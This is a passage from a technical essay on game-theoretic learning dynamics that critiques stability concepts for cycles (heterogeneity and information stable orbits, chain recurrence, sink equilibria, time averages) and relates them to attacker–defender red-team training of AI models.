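Both brackets are zero at about (0.34, 0.35), the only mixed Nash equilibrium. Play does not converge to this point, because a small displacement from it switches sides and grows by about 9 percent at each step. Play instead settles into alternating between roughly (0.40, 0.28) and (0.27, 0.42). (The paper gives the points as (0.40, 0.26) and (0.28, 0.42), apparently with 0.26 and 0.28 swapped.) Members of each role also play one another, so whether the contest between the roles causes this oscillation is a separate question.

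The equilibrium is evolutionarily stable by Dubey and colleagues' own definition, although they state that it is not and present the oscillation as taking the place of a stable equilibrium. Let u and v be small displacements of x and y from the equilibrium. The equilibrium mixture outperforms the nearby one in role 1 if 9.2u² − 0.09uv is positive, and in role 2 if 9.2v² + 0.11uv is positive. These add up to 9.2u² + 0.02uv + 9.2v², which is positive for every displacement, so at least one of them must be positive. The equilibrium is therefore evolutionarily stable, and the map overshoots it.

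Example 1 thus belongs with the paper's Example 3, where the authors do find an ESS. The equilibrium there is (0.5, 0.5), and the map is

new x = x + x(1 − x)(3.5 − 9x + 2y)

new y = y + y(1 − y)(3.5 + 2x − 9y)

If both roles start slightly too high, or both slightly too low, the error shrinks by a quarter at each step. If one is too high and the other too low, the error changes sign and grows by 75 percent. The population ends up in one of two attracting orbits, depending on where it starts. One alternates between (0.80, 0.31) and (0.31, 0.80), and the other between (0.19, 0.68) and (0.68, 0.19).

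The definition of a two-role heterogeneity stable orbit applies the weighted comparison to each role and requires the orbit's mixture to earn the larger weighted total in at least one of them. Dynamically, this means that after one lap a nearby path must have moved towards the orbit in x or in y. Dubey and colleagues check numerically that the attracting orbits in their examples meet this condition, and they state a general proposition that every attracting periodic orbit does. They note that the converse fails, because a path can move towards the orbit in one role while moving away faster in the other.

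The proof of the proposition has a gap. It assumes that a path near an attracting orbit is closer to it after every lap. That is true with one variable (apart from borderline cases), but with two variables a path can swing outward before it comes in. Consider the map

new x = x + x(1 − x)(0.4 + 0.2x − y)

new y = y + y(1 − y)(0.25 + x − 1.5y)

Its equilibrium (0.5, 0.5) is attracting, with eigenvalues of modulus 0.85, but a path starting at (0.51, 0.501) moves next to about (0.5102, 0.5031), which is farther from the equilibrium in both coordinates. A fixed point counts as an orbit of one step, so this attracting orbit fails the definition. The proposition holds for orbits that nearby paths approach on every lap, but not every attracting orbit has this property.

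### Oscillations that depend on the size of the payoffs

Dubey and colleagues note that in the continuous replicator dynamics, an ESS that uses every strategy attracts all paths on which every strategy is in use. Examples 1 and 3 both have such an ESS, so neither would oscillate in continuous time, and their oscillations come from the size of the jumps.

The jumps depend on the scale of the payoffs. *Weight of fitness deviation governs strict physical chaos in replicator dynamics* (2017) shows that multiplying the payoff differences by a constant leaves every Nash equilibrium and ESS unchanged but can make the map chaotic. Scaling the payoffs down has the opposite effect. In Example 3, halving all payoffs changes the larger of the two error factors from −1.75 to −0.375, and play that starts near the equilibrium converges to it. In the first Leader game, halving the payoffs changes the factor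 at the ESS from −1.62 to −0.31.

The group defends the map as a model in its own right. It suits species whose generations do not overlap, and researchers have also used it to model cultural transmission, imitation and reinforcement learning. Its oscillations are real for a population that changes in discrete steps. For two AI models, though, the scale of the payoffs works like the step size of the training algorithm. If an oscillation disappears when the developer halves the step size, a supporter of fixed points can reasonably regard it as a side effect of the training settings.

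### Dropping the weights

Some of the same researchers have criticised the heterogeneity stable orbit. In *Periodic orbits in deterministic discrete-time evolutionary game dynamics*, Bhattacharjee, Dubey and colleagues (2022) call the weighting by H "somewhat ad hoc". They also find it odd that the definition lets the nearby population evolve over the cycle while the mutant playing against it keeps its initial mixture.

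Their alternative, the information stable orbit, uses unweighted payoffs and an evolving mutant. In the notation above, the condition is

P(x̂₁, x₁) + … + P(x̂₁, xₘ) > P(x₁, x₁) + … + P(xₘ, xₘ)

from each point of the orbit in turn. The orbit's mixture must do better against the evolving mutant than the mutant does against itself. The name comes from the KL divergence, the same measure that the training penalties use. Near an ESS, the divergence between the ESS and the population's state falls over time in the continuous dynamics. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if the divergence from a point on the orbit falls over each lap, the orbit satisfies their condition. They extend the definition to a broad family of other rules, including logit dynamics, in which individuals favour better strategies without always choosing the best.

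The new definition avoids both criticisms but no longer distinguishes stable orbits from unstable ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that every two-step orbit of the map satisfies it. At the first step, the mutant is almost identical to the orbit's mixture, so their payoffs are almost equal. At the second step, the mutant population is near the orbit's other point, where selection is about to push it back, so the original mixture earns clearly more. This second gap determines the comparison, and a tiny initial displacement barely changes it. The orbit at 0.14 and 0.80 in the table fails the heterogeneity condition but passes this one by a wide margin.

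Longer orbits all pass, by a short argument that is not in the paper, although Bhattacharjee and colleagues conjecture that some unstable ones fail. A strategy whose share triples and then falls back to its starting level grows by 200 percent and shrinks by 67 percent, so its growth rates add up to more than zero. The same is true of any share that changes on a periodic orbit of two or more steps. Each share returns to its start, so its growth factors multiply to 1 and their logarithms add up to zero. If z is the growth rate at a step, the growth factor is 1 + z, and ln(1 + z) is less than z unless z is zero. The growth rates of a changing share must therefore have a positive sum. In this map a strategy's growth rate is its payoff minus the population's average payoff. Averaging the summed rates with the shares in x̂₁ as weights therefore shows that x̂₁ earns more over one cycle than the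 evolving population earns against itself. The gap is a fixed amount, so it remains positive under any small enough displacement.

Every periodic orbit on which all strategies are in use is therefore an information stable orbit. The definition for two roles has the same problem, as Dubey and colleagues partly recognise when they prove that every two-step orbit satisfies it.

### Oscillations in continuous time

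Smaller steps cannot remove an oscillation that exists in continuous time. *Oscillatory evolutionarily stable state and limit cycle in replicator dynamics* (Chakraborty, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) studies such oscillations in a single population. The analysis requires at least four strategies because the single-population replicator equations have no limit cycles with fewer.

Their definition compares averages over a period. Let r(t) be the resident population's mixture at time t as it moves round a cycle of period τ, and let m(t) be the mutants' mixture. Write m̄(t) for the mutants' average mixture over the preceding period, and A for the payoff matrix, so that p·Aq is the payoff of mixture p against mixture q. The cycle is an oscillatory ESS if, for every mutant path close to it,

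average of r(t)·A m̄(t) > average of m(t)·A m̄(t)

with both averages taken over one period. If nothing moves, this becomes the usual ESS condition. The authors also give a version in terms of invasion, where a small fraction of mutants with any mixture enters the population, and they argue that the two versions are equivalent.

The main theorem is that an oscillatory ESS is an attracting cycle of the replicator dynamics. The proof uses the population's squared distance from the cycle, measured once per period with more weight on rare strategies. To a first approximation, the change in this distance over a period is τ times the amount by which the mutants' average payoff exceeds the residents', so the distance shrinks if the residents earn more.

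In the discrete results, the theorems show that attraction implies the definition. Here the definition is meant to guarantee attraction instead, and some attracting cycles don't satisfy it. Chakraborty and colleagues found by trial and error two four-strategy games that differ only in the payoffs against the third strategy. Both games have an attracting cycle and no ESS. In one, the inequality holds for all the neighbouring paths they tested. In the other, some neighbouring paths violate it but still approach the cycle.

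### Mutants that tie or win

A simple calculation, which is not in the paper, shows whether the inequality can hold for every mutant. Let c be the average mixture over the cycle.

One possible mutant follows the same cycle but starts slightly later. Its average over any full period is c, so the residents' side of the inequality is the average of r(t)·Ac, which is c·Ac. The mutants' side is also c·Ac, because they average c too. The two sides are equal, so the strict inequality that the definition requires does not hold.

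A mutant that plays the constant mixture c also averages c over the preceding period, and both sides again equal c·Ac.

The delayed cycle is arguably not a mutant, since it is the same oscillation at a different phase. The tie matches the dynamics, where a population that starts slightly further along the cycle stays ahead forever. A sensible definition can ignore such shifts, but it cannot ignore the constant mixture, which is a different way of playing and falls under the invasion version of the definition. The version for nearby mutants may exclude the constant mixture as too distant, but a blend of 99 percent r(t) and 1 percent c is close enough to count. This blend is a slightly smaller oscillation with the same average, and it also ties.

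Other nearby mutants do better than tie. Suppose a mutant copies the cycle but shifts its mixture by a small constant amount s, using some strategies a little more and others a little less. All the strategies in use earn the same against c, so the residents' advantage over this mutant is −s·As. In the game whose cycle the paper reports as passing, if the mutant uses the second and third strategies one percentage point less each and the fourth two points more, the residents' advantage is about −0.0005, so the mutant wins.

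If a cycle uses every strategy, no choice of payoffs lets the residents beat every constant shift s. That would require −s·As to be positive for every s, which is exactly the condition for the mixed equilibrium to be an ESS. But when an ESS uses every strategy, all paths on which every strategy is in use converge to it, so the cycle could not exist.

The definition therefore needs to restrict which mutants count. The paper's numerical test suggests a restriction, because it uses only nearby paths that themselves follow the replicator equations. With that restriction, and with shifts along the cycle set aside, the shifted and blended mutants no longer count. The constant mixture c does follow the equations, since it is the mixed equilibrium and stays constant under them, so it is excluded only because it is too far from the cycle.

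Chakraborty and colleagues also argue that a game can have at most one oscillatory ESS that uses every strategy, but the same fact about averages weakens this result. Their proof sets aside as "non-generic" the case where two oscillations have the same average. When a game has a single mixed equilibrium that uses every strategy, however, all cycles that use every strategy average to that equilibrium, so the proof does not cover such games.

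Chakraborty and colleagues contrast their approach with earlier ecological work, which called a cycle evolutionarily stable if the dynamics return to it. But once mutants must follow the replicator equations, their own definition also depends on the dynamics, and it rejects some cycles that attract. The ecological criterion is simpler and more accurate for predicting where a population will end up. A definition based on payoffs would be more useful than that criterion if it also covered mutants that do not follow the dynamics, but those are the mutants that can beat the cycle.

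## The case from learning theory for lasting behaviour

A definition of equilibrium can also depend only on where learning ends up, not on payoffs. The computer scientists Papadimitriou and Piliouras take this approach in *Game Dynamics as the Meaning of a Game*, where they treat a game as an experiment whose outcome is whatever the players end up doing as they learn.

A common defence of the Nash equilibrium is that players will eventually reach it. When a learning rule fails to reach it, game theorists have tended to see a flaw in the rule, but Papadimitriou and Piliouras see a flaw in the equilibrium concept. They also object that a game can have many Nash equilibria, with no agreed way to choose among them, and that finding even one can take an impractical amount of computation.

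In their proposal, a state is an outcome if learning keeps returning to it, even after a small disturbance. They compare matching pennies with a coordination game, in which both players win by making compatible choices. Under the replicator dynamics, each game has five fixed points: the four pure pairs and the even mixture. In the coordination game, almost every path ends at one of the two winning pairs, so those two are the outcomes. The even mixture is a Nash equilibrium but not an outcome, because play reaches it only by starting there or on one of the rare paths that lead to it. They conclude that in matching pennies "all points are outcomes".

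### Returning with the help of small nudges

In larger games, paths can be chaotic, so requiring an exact return would be too strict. Papadimitriou and Piliouras therefore use a looser idea, chain recurrence, which the mathematician Charles Conley introduced in the 1970s. A state is chain recurrent if, for any limit on the size of a nudge, however small, the system can return to that state with a finite number of nudges within the limit and a stretch of ordinary learning between nudges. Papadimitriou and Piliouras picture Alice simulating the system on a computer while Bob controls the rounding errors. A state is chain recurrent if Bob can always convince Alice that she is on a cycle, however precise her computer is.

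In matching pennies, learning that starts from any state where both players use both options returns to that state without nudges, because the ovals close. Nudges can also move play from one oval to another. Suppose play is at x = 0.5, y = 0.8 and Bob wants to raise y to 0.9 with nudges of 0.01. He lets learning run for a full lap, nudges y to 0.81, and repeats this until he has made ten nudges. With nudges of 0.001 he needs a hundred. He can return by nudging y down in the same way. Play that starts on an edge of the square can also return to its starting state, since it runs along each edge towards a corner and a nudge carries it past the corner onto the next edge. All the states therefore belong to one chain component, a set in which nudged learning can get from any state to any other.

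Conley proved that every path in a bounded system like this one approaches the chain recurrent states. Some quantity falls along every path outside these states and stays constant within each of their components. Because learning always converges to these states, they have an advantage over Nash equilibrium as a forecast.

Play can leave some components for good after the slightest nudge. One example is the even mixture in the coordination game, which is a component by itself. The candidates for a final outcome are the sink chain components, which learning cannot leave even with such nudges. Papadimitriou and Piliouras conjectured that every game has at least one sink chain component, and Biggar and Shames (2022) prove this for the replicator dynamics in *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph*.

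### The preference graph

Chain components are hard to compute directly, so Papadimitriou and Piliouras propose a simpler stand-in. Draw a point for every combination of pure strategies, and draw an arrow between two combinations if a single player can get from one to the other by switching and does better by doing so. This is the preference graph (or response graph). In the email and web page game it is a loop:

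1. The defender screens email and the attacker uses email. The attacker gains by switching to web pages.
2. The defender screens email and the attacker uses web pages. The defender gains by switching to web pages.
3. The defender screens web pages and the attacker uses web pages. The attacker gains by switching to email.
4. The defender screens web pages and the attacker uses email. The defender gains by switching to email, which leads back to step 1.

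A sink equilibrium is a set of combinations that no arrow leads out of, and in which every combination can be reached from every other by following the arrows. If the set has only one combination, it is a pure Nash equilibrium, at least when no player is indifferent between options. Here the sink equilibrium consists of all four combinations.

Suppose the attacker has a third option, a phone call that always fails and in which the attacker loses 2 and the defender gains 2. Arrows lead from the phone call to the other two options but never back, so the sink equilibrium is still the loop of four. The predicted result is that the attacker will give up phone calls, and this is correct under the replicator dynamics. The share of phone calls shrinks to nothing, and play settles towards one of the old ovals, depending on where it started.

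The square that contains all the ovals is an attractor in this game, meaning a smallest set that all nearby paths approach, but none of the ovals is an attracting cycle. A result about attractors in this literature may therefore concern a whole region of neutral cycles.

Biggar and Shames prove that every attractor of the replicator dynamics contains at least one sink equilibrium, and they conjectured that the two match one to one. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025), in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, disprove the conjecture. Part of their three-player counterexample gives each player two options. If all three players use their second option with the same probability w, the replicator equations reduce to

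w′ = w(1 − w)(2w − 1)²

This is never negative. Play that starts just above w = 0 rises to ½, and a small nudge past ½ sends it on to 1. The preference graph has no route between the two ends, because each arrow is a switch by one player and here all three move together. The two ends belong to different sink equilibria, so a single attractor contains both equilibria. A more elaborate construction merges sink equilibria in the same way with two players.

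For two-player games, Biggar and Papadimitriou also give a condition under which the sink equilibrium determines the attractor exactly. It applies to blocks of two options per player in which exactly three of the four combinations belong to the sink equilibrium. At the combination diagonally opposite the excluded one, the two players' gains from switching must add up to zero or less, counting losses as negative gains. The condition is quick to check from the payoff table, and every two-player zero-sum game satisfies it.

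For opponents with exactly opposed interests, then, the graph is reliable but often uninformative. According to *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games* (2023), if a zero-sum game has an equilibrium that uses every option, the graph is connected and the sink chain component is the whole game. Matching pennies is therefore a typical case.

The concept is more useful when a game has several sink equilibria. In *Swim till You Sink*, Hakim, Milionis and colleagues (2024) describe a game as a function that turns a probability distribution over starting points into one over sink equilibria. In a symmetric coordination game, evenly spread starting points lead to each winning pair half the time. A zero-sum game has only one sink equilibrium, so every starting distribution leads to it. Hakim and colleagues show that finding the sink equilibria takes little more time than reading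 the payoff table. That helps less with language models, because a table of every possible prompt and answer would be far too large. They also note that the problem is intractable for some compactly described games.

### Ranking agents with α-Rank

The idea has already had a practical use in evaluating agents. Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, treat each trained agent as a single strategy and fill the payoff table with results from matches between agents. They then imagine a population of m individuals for each role, all using the same agent. Occasionally one individual switches to another agent at random. Individuals tend to copy others who do better, so the newcomer either takes over its population or dies out. It takes over with probability

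(1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−mαΔ))

where Δ is its payoff advantage and α sets how strongly individuals favour success. With m = 50 and α = 0.1, a newcomer with an advantage of 2, as in matching pennies, takes over about 18 percent of the time. One with a disadvantage of 2 does so about once in 100,000 attempts. The populations therefore nearly always follow the arrows of the preference graph. The rare moves against the arrows let the process escape from any one sink equilibrium, which gives a single long-run distribution even if there are several. An agent's score is the share of time its population spends using it.

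Omidshafiei and colleagues applied α-Rank to versions of the Go program AlphaGo, its successor AlphaZero, and agents that play simulated football and poker. An ordinary rating puts agents on a single scale, which is misleading if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. α-Rank gives similar scores to agents in such a loop if their advantages over one another are similar, and scores near zero to agents that the others drive out.

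An agent can score highly and still be easy to exploit. In matching pennies, the process spends a quarter of its time at each combination, so "always screen email" and "always screen web pages" tie for first place. Both have an exploitability of 1, the highest possible in this game. Omidshafiei and colleagues present the method as a description of which agents persist, not as advice on which to use.

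The method also relies on sink equilibria being good stand-ins for the outcomes of learning. Biggar and Shames had written that a one-to-one match between the two would greatly strengthen the case for α-Rank, so the 2025 counterexamples weaken that case for games in general. The match still holds in two-player zero-sum games.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

If some learning rule always led to Nash equilibrium, there would be less need for a new concept. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, prove that, in one precise sense, no such rule exists. Their example is a game that Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens published in 1986. The row player's payoff comes first:

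| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| B | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| C | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Because of the ties, this game has infinitely many Nash equilibria. Six are pure: (A, A), (A, C), (B, C), (B, B), (C, B) and (C, A). A line of mixed equilibria joins each of these to the next, and the last to the first, forming a closed loop.

Milionis and colleagues count a learning rule as converging to Nash equilibrium only if its chain recurrent states are exactly the Nash equilibria. In this game the equilibria form a loop, so every path would have to converge to that loop. But the space of all strategy pairs has no hole, and continuous motion cannot shrink such a space into a narrow ring around a hole. Therefore, no learning rule can meet their condition in this game.

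The theorem also holds for approximate equilibria. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it covers states where each player could gain up to about 0.09 by deviating. This version still holds when the payoffs change slightly, so it does not depend on exact ties. However, both versions apply only to rules in which the current strategies alone determine the next ones. They exclude rules with randomness, some of which do converge to approximate equilibria, and rules with memory, such as optimistic updates.

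*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) explains that the theorem is weaker than its common summary, which is that in some games no learning rule reaches equilibrium from every starting point. In the Kohlberg–Mertens game, a rule can reach a Nash equilibrium from every starting point by moving straight towards one chosen equilibrium, say (A, A), and stopping if it meets another on the way.

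It fails the theorem's test only because nudges could return play to states that are not equilibria. A nudge can send play resting at (B, B) in a straight line to (A, A), through states that are not equilibria. Since every equilibrium is a resting point, further nudges can then move play around the loop and back to (B, B). The states on the straight line are therefore chain recurrent.

That detour is possible only because the equilibria form a continuous loop, which makes the game degenerate. Almost all games are non-degenerate and have a finite number of separate equilibria. Milionis and colleagues had themselves proved that moving straight to a chosen equilibrium passes even the strict test in those games. Biggar and colleagues add a second family of rules that works in every non-degenerate game and can end at different equilibria from different starting points.

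Neither family is a plausible account of learning, because a player has to know an equilibrium to head for it. Biggar and colleagues suggest that the obstacle is the difficulty of computing each step, and they prove this for the straight-line rule. If a player could efficiently compute the rule's direction at even one point, that direction would define a line with an equilibrium on it. Finding an equilibrium on a given line is easy, so the player would have a fast method for computing Nash equilibria, which most complexity theorists believe does not exist. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every rule that converges to equilibrium in all games has steps that are similarly hard to compute. The conjecture is open, and they show that the usual kind of proof is unlikely to settle it.

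Neither obstacle applies to two players with exactly opposed interests. The equilibria of a zero-sum game form a convex set, which has no holes, and a rule that moves straight to the nearest equilibrium passes the strict test. An equilibrium of a zero-sum game can also be computed quickly from the payoff table, and the optimistic and extragradient methods converge without anyone computing it first. The impossibility results are therefore a reason to doubt that Nash equilibrium predicts the outcome in every game, but not a reason to expect that an attacker and a defender with opposed rewards must cycle.

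### A cycle that pays better than equilibrium

Another reason to take cycles seriously is that players can be better off on them. The standard example is Mismatching Pennies, a three-player game due to James Jordan. Each player shows heads or tails and wants to differ from the previous player, and the first wants to differ from the third. Robert Kleinberg and colleagues showed in 2011 that for some payoffs the replicator dynamics converge to a cycle through six combinations of pure strategies. The players' total payoff on that cycle can be arbitrarily higher than at the Nash equilibrium, as *Preference graphs* (Biggar and Shames, 2025) recounts.

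Suppose three players in a circle each show heads or tails. A player earns 9 for showing tails when the previous player shows heads, 1 for showing heads when the previous player shows tails, and nothing for a match. At the only Nash equilibrium, each player shows heads 10 percent of the time and earns 0.9 on average, for a total of 2.7. If all three coins match, everyone earns nothing and would gain by switching. In each of the other six combinations, one player earns 9, one earns 1 and one earns nothing, for a total of 10. Only the player who earns nothing gains by switching, and that switch leads to another of the six, so play cycles through them. Raising the 9 raises the cycle's total without limit, while the equilibrium total stays below 3.

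The six combinations are the game's only sink equilibrium. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, prove that a sink equilibrium consisting of a single cycle, like this one, attracts under the replicator dynamics whatever the sizes of the payoffs. The four-step loop of matching pennies is an exception.

Someone who assumed that play in Jordan's game would reach equilibrium would be wrong about both what the players do and how much they earn. Unlike in Jordan's game, a cycle in a two-player zero-sum game can't raise the total payoff and can only move payoff from one player to the other. Red-team rewards are often not exactly opposed, so a cycle could raise the total. But a developer cares about the defender's share, and in Jordan's game one player earns nothing at every step of the cycle. Two-player games can have six-step cycles too, as in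 Lloyd Shapley's example, but that game is not zero-sum either.

### How much it predicts about two opponents

Biggar and Shames want a solution that almost all paths converge to, that exists in every game, and that is efficient to compute. The set of all possible strategies meets these conditions but is "not a particularly enlightening solution", so they ask for the smallest set that does. In matching pennies, however, the smallest set that learning cannot leave, even when nudged, is the set of all strategies, so this concept predicts very little about the game.

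A supporter could reply that this is the correct answer. Even a little noise in training carries play from one oval to another, so any narrower forecast will eventually fail. This is a fair defence for the replicator dynamics in matching pennies, where it is better to admit that the long run is unpredictable than to forecast an even mixture that play never reaches.

The defence depends on the learning rule, though. A slight entropy bonus is enough to make the even mixture the only chain recurrent state in which both players use both options. The lasting behaviour therefore depends on both the game and the learning rule. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras choose the replicator dynamics, which they treat as the natural model of how players behave. That may be reasonable for a theory of games in general, but a developer can pick an update rule that converges.

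Sink equilibria can also include behaviour that learning eliminates. Suppose the attacker's third option is a clumsy version of the web page attack that always earns 0.2 less than the good version. Under the replicator dynamics, its share shrinks to zero from any start that includes the good version. But when the defender screens email, the clumsy attack beats an email attack, so an arrow leads from the email attack to the clumsy one. The whole graph is connected, so the sink equilibrium includes the clumsy attack. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025) describe a game with the same feature and suggest that a weaker notion of convergence might give sharper predictions.

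Milionis and colleagues themselves call the chain recurrent set "brittle", because small changes to the learning rule can alter it completely, as the entropy bonus does, and learning rules are only rough models of what players do. They propose using Morse decompositions instead, which divide the lasting behaviour into larger blocks and record which blocks play can move between. Such a division can survive small changes to the rule because it ignores fine detail. But for the replicator dynamics in matching pennies, the only block is the whole square, so the coarser description is no more informative about where play will be.

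## The case for the average over the cycle

Under the replicator dynamics, nudges can move play in matching pennies anywhere in the square, but over any complete loop each player uses each option half of the time on average, which is the Nash equilibrium mixture. A third view therefore accepts that the players cycle and treats their average mixture over a loop as the solution.

### Why the average of a cycle is an equilibrium

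In the replicator equations, the logarithm of the ratio between two options' shares changes at a rate equal to the difference between their payoffs. For the defender in matching pennies, this means

d/dt ln(x/(1 − x)) = 4y − 2

Over one cycle, x returns to its starting value, so the total change on the left side of the equation is zero. The average of 4y − 2 must also be zero, so the average of y is one half. The attacker's equation gives the same average for x.

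We could have guessed that answer from symmetry, so a lopsided game is a better check. Suppose that when an email attack gets through, the defender loses 3 instead of 1 and the attacker gains 3. The defender's advantage from screening email is now 6y − 2, and the attacker's advantage from attacking by email is 4 − 6x. The loops are no longer symmetrical, but the averages have to be y = 1/3 and x = 2/3, which are the equilibrium mixtures.

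The same steps work in any two-population game. Payoffs are linear in the opponent's mixture, so the average payoff difference between two options equals their difference against the opponent's average mixture. On a closed orbit that difference is zero, so each player's options all do equally well against the other's average, and the two averages form a Nash equilibrium. The result also holds in the long run for a path that doesn't close, provided every share stays above some positive minimum. The logarithm on the left then stays bounded, so dividing it by the elapsed time sends it to zero.

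On such an orbit, each player also earns its equilibrium payoff on average. A cycle can yield higher average payoffs than the equilibrium only where the theorem doesn't apply. Jordan's three-player game is one such case, because play approaches the corners and some strategies' shares come arbitrarily close to zero.

### What learning without regret guarantees

A broader guarantee comes from regret, which is the average payoff of the best fixed strategy in hindsight minus the average payoff the player earned. A learning rule has no regret if this difference falls to zero or below over time, whatever the opponents do.

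The replicator dynamics qualify because a player's average regret under them shrinks to zero. The logarithm of an option's share grows at a rate equal to the option's payoff minus the player's current payoff. A share can't exceed 1, so its logarithm can rise by at most ln(1/s), where s is the starting share. After time t, the player's average regret about not having used that option throughout is therefore at most ln(1/s)/t. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove a bound that shrinks at the same rate for a family of continuous-time rules. In discrete time, worst-case average regret shrinks only as 1/√t.

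In a zero-sum game, if both agents have low regret, their average mixtures are hard to exploit. Let the defender's average payoff be u, and let the regrets be r for the defender and q for the attacker. The best fixed defence against the attacker's average mixture earns at most u + r, so the value of the game to the defender is at most u + r. The defender's average mixture earns at least u − q against any fixed attack, so its exploitability is at most r + q.

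For the matching-pennies path that starts at x = 0.5 and y = 0.8, the bound is (ln 2 + ln 5)/t, or about 2.3/t. After 100 units of time (about 14 laps), the defender's average mixture has an exploitability of at most 0.023. The defender's mixture at any one moment still swings as widely as before.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues point out that you can't tell from regret whether play converges, cycles or is chaotic. This is an advantage for someone who wants only the average, since the guarantee holds in all three cases. The two learners can also use different no-regret rules, as two separately designed agents might.

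When the rewards are not exactly opposed, the guarantee is weaker. The distribution of strategy combinations the players have used then approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Each of these is a probability distribution over combinations under which no player would gain by committing to one fixed strategy before the combination is drawn.

That can permit very poor play. Take a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 1, a loss scores −2 and a tie scores 0, and add a clumsy version of each move that works the same way but lowers its user's score by 0.1. Suppose both players always choose the same clumsy move, with rock, paper and scissors each coming up a third of the time. Each player then loses 0.1 per round. A player who always played ordinary rock instead would win, tie and lose equally often, and so lose an average of a third of a point per round. Neither player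 gains by committing to a fixed move, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though each clumsy move always scores 0.1 less than its ordinary version. Mertikopoulos and colleagues cite a general result of this kind by Yannick Viossat and Andriy Zapechelnyuk.

The arrangement lasts only because the players' strategies change together. After training, a defender keeps its own mixture of strategies but loses its coordination with the attacker it trained against.

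The guarantee weakens gradually as the game moves away from zero-sum. If the two rewards always add up to within ε of zero, the bound on how far an attacker could push down the defender's payoff rises by at most 2ε. Small side rewards, such as those for formatting, would therefore do limited damage, but red-team rewards can be much further from zero-sum.

### When the average itself keeps moving

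Fictitious play is a learning rule in which each player chooses a best response to the average of the opponent's past play. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that these averages converge to equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game. In matching pennies, the players cycle through the four combinations of moves forever. In the continuous-time version, each run of one combination lasts equally long, so the hundredth run is only a hundredth of the history and barely changes the average.

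Longer cycles behave differently. *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Krishna and Sjöström, 1995) studies continuous-time fictitious play that repeats a fixed sequence of strategy combinations. It proves that, for almost all games and starting points, such play cannot converge to a mixed equilibrium in which each player uses more than two strategies.

The proof follows the lengths of the runs. A player who switches from one strategy to another is indifferent between them at that moment. These indifference conditions give a matrix that turns the run lengths of one round into those of the next. The product of the matrix's non-zero eigenvalues is 1. When each player uses at least three strategies, those eigenvalues almost never all have modulus 1, so at least one has modulus greater than 1 and the runs grow exponentially. If each run is one and a half times as long as the one before, the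 newest always makes up about a third of the history, so the average keeps shifting towards the most recent play.

Biggar and Papadimitriou summarise the result as saying that averages fail on any cycle of more than four steps in a two-player game with an equilibrium that uses every strategy. They also extend it to games with more players. The classic example is a three-strategy game that Shapley published in 1964.

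Replicator averages can fail in the same way. Integrating the earlier equation shows that ln(x/(1 − x)) equals its starting value plus t times the advantage of screening email against the attacker's average so far. As t grows, even a small advantage puts nearly all the weight on one option, so the player behaves almost as in fictitious play. Hofbauer and colleagues study this resemblance in *Time average replicator and best reply dynamics*. Biggar and Papadimitriou report that in Shapley's and Jordan's games, the replicator's average approaches the same closed path as fictitious play and keeps moving around it.

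Zero-sum games are among the exceptions to Krishna and Sjöström's theorem, because "almost all games" leaves out games whose payoffs satisfy an exact equation. The failure therefore matters for red-team training mainly when the agents' rewards are not opposed. Krishna and Sjöström also mention Hofbauer's conjecture that zero-sum games are essentially the only ones where fictitious play converges to a well-behaved mixed equilibrium.

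### Giving recent play more weight

The average keeps moving in these games because the players give equal weight to every past round. As the history lengthens, each new round changes their beliefs less, so each cycle takes longer. In *Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria*, Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins (2009) instead have the players give older rounds less weight. The most recent round gets a weight of 1, the one before it δ, the one before that δ², and so on, with δ below 1. Beliefs still cycle, but at a steady speed, so the average of play settles down.

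The closed path that beliefs follow is called the Shapley polygon. As forgetting becomes very slow and players' mistakes become very rare, average play approaches the time average of the Shapley polygon, or TASP. Benaïm and colleagues prove this for a single population playing games with one cycle of best responses, like rock-paper-scissors, when the mixed equilibrium is unstable. They warn that other games with more than three strategies may have several polygons or chaotic paths.

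The TASP can be close to the Nash equilibrium. In one three-strategy game, the equilibrium is (0.28, 0.31, 0.41) and the TASP is (0.29, 0.34, 0.37), so an observer who saw only average play could easily conclude that the players had reached equilibrium. Adding a fourth strategy called "Dumb", which is never the best response to any single strategy, can move the two far apart. In one example, the equilibrium uses Dumb 85 percent of the time and the TASP never uses it.

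The TASP is a better forecast than an average that never settles, but no one should adopt it as a mixture, because it keeps the frequencies of the cycle without the timing that produced its payoffs. In the three-strategy game, the whole population moves round the polygon in step, so everyone ties and earns zero. Two players who independently drew their moves from the TASP would instead lose about 0.54 per round on average, and either could gain about 0.09 by always using the second strategy.

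### Laboratory tests

*Testing the TASP* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2010) used the Dumb strategy to test the idea on people. It compared two games with the same equilibrium, in which players use Dumb half the time. In one game, learning should converge to the equilibrium. In the other, it should cycle among the remaining three strategies, so the TASP does not include Dumb. The main experiment had 144 subjects in groups of 12, and a computer randomly paired the members of each group for 80 rounds. Half of the sessions paid 2.5 times as much per point as the others.

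Subjects chose Dumb 26 percent of the time in the unstable game with high pay and 37 percent with low pay. In the stable game, they chose it 38 percent of the time with high pay and 42 percent with low pay. The stability of the equilibrium therefore seems to matter, at least when the stakes are high, and Nash equilibrium can't explain why. But 26 percent is far from zero and very near the 25 percent that random choice would produce. In longer sessions of 160 rounds, subjects in the unstable game still chose Dumb between 33 and 40 percent of the time during the second half. Subjects also responded to payoffs much too weakly for the theory to predict cycles.

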